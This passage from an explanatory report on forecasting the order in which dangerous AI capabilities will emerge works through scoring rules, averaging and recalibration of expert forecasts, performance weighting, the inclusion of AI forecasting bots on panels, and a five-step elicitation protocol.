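The last term measures how much the experts disagree, and it cannot be negative. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.90 that cyber comes before biology, and another gives 0.50. If cyber comes first, they score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the combined forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09. If biology comes first, the experts average 0.53 and the combined forecast scores 0.49. In both cases, the combined forecast does better than the experts' average by 0.04.

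This guarantees only that the combined forecast beats the experts' average score. In the example, one expert scored far better than the combined forecast when cyber came first, but nobody knew in advance which expert that would be.

The log score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the experts' own log scores. Averaging also protects the panel from a single overconfident member, because the score stays finite as long as at least one expert gave the actual order a nonzero probability.

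However, averages tend to be underconfident. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each has a different piece of evidence that justifies a probability of 0.70. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and get a probability of 0.84. The average is still 0.70, the same as if the second expert had only repeated the first.

Recalibration corrects for this by moving the average away from 0.50. One common formula is

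pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, it turns 0.70 into 0.84, the right answer for the two experts. If they had both read the same paper, 0.70 would have been right already and recalibration would have made the forecast overconfident. The best value of a therefore depends on how much evidence the experts share, and organisers normally estimate it from a long record of past forecasts. AI panels do not have one, and their members probably share a great deal of evidence, so a should stay close to 1.

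Recalibrating each pair separately can also create contradictions. In the panel with the voting cycle, each of the three statements had a probability of two thirds. With a = 2, each rises to 0.80, for a total of 2.4, but the total in a consistent forecast can be at most 2. Organisers can avoid this by raising the probabilities of the full orders to the power a and rescaling them to add up to 1.

### Weighting experts by their record

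Organisers could give more weight to experts who have done well before. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts give a range for the answer to each of several "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. An expert gains weight if the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow. Experts whose ranges are too inaccurate get no weight.

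Meteorologists do something similar with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each member of an ensemble by its contribution to recent forecasting skill. Schefzik and colleagues report that the training period is commonly 20 to 40 days. If the members are indistinguishable, they get equal weights.

With a short record, such weights mostly reflect luck. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 for every question, and one expert always says 0.70 while another always says 0.50. The better expert has the worse Brier score 22 per cent of the time after three independent questions, and about 8 per cent of the time after 30. The three pairwise comparisons in an order of three capabilities provide less evidence than three independent questions, because the pairs overlap.

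Seed questions about benchmark results could provide a longer track record within a year, but an expert who predicts coding scores well may know little about biological weapons. Job titles are not a good guide either, since superforecasters and experts did about equally well in the 2022 tournament described earlier. Equal weights are the safest starting point. If seed questions later show large and persistent differences in accuracy, organisers can shift partly towards weights based on performance.

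### AI systems on the panel

AI systems now forecast well enough to be panel members. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. In the newer comparison, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

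The choice of bots mattered a lot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so adding more AI systems to a panel can make its forecasts worse.

Other evidence suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are compared with human forecasts that date from 2024 and have not been updated since. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

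There are hardly any prediction markets on the order in which dangerous capabilities will appear, so an AI system that forecasts well by adjusting a good market price may do much worse here. Skill on ordinary questions is still a reason to include AI systems' forecasts, but not to give them most of the weight.

AI systems can also give probabilities for all 120 orders of five capabilities without tiring. But bots that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Ten bots whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent forecasters, according to the formula for dependent cases in the previous section. Organisers should therefore average the forecasts of bots that share a model before adding them to the panel. They should also disclose when a system is forecasting its own developer's thresholds.

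If organisers publish each group's forecasts separately, readers can judge the AI systems' influence. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already does this for other subjects. It lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasoning.

### A workable protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods in this and earlier sections. No one appears to have tested it as a whole.

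1. Fix the thresholds. Choose three to five capabilities at stated levels, and copy out the exact wording. Set a deadline, a rule for arrivals and ties, and a panel to settle disputes.
2. Ask the experts. Each one privately writes ten equally likely futures, with a date for every capability or "not by the deadline", and answers a few pairwise questions as a check. The organiser returns any contradictions. Experts then read one another's reasons anonymously and may revise their answers once.
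3. Pool the futures. Twenty experts with ten futures each provide 200, all with equal weight. The share in which cyber comes before biology is the combined pairwise probability, and the same 200 futures give the probabilities for places, dates and full orders. Mixing in a 5 per cent share of equal odds on every possible outcome ensures that none has a probability of zero.
4. Publish the combined forecast, with separate figures for people and AI systems. A third party keeps the individual forecasts sealed until the deadline.
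5. Score the forecast at the deadline. Use the Brier score for each pair, with the four possible answers from the previous section, and add the log score for the full outcome if the list is short. Compare the results with equal odds and with a harder reference chosen in step 1, and publish every member's score as well as the panel's.

The panel should repeat steps 2 to 4 at fixed intervals, perhaps twice a year, because a forecast soon goes out of date. The organiser should keep every earlier forecast and score each one against a reference that includes only what people knew when the experts made that forecast.
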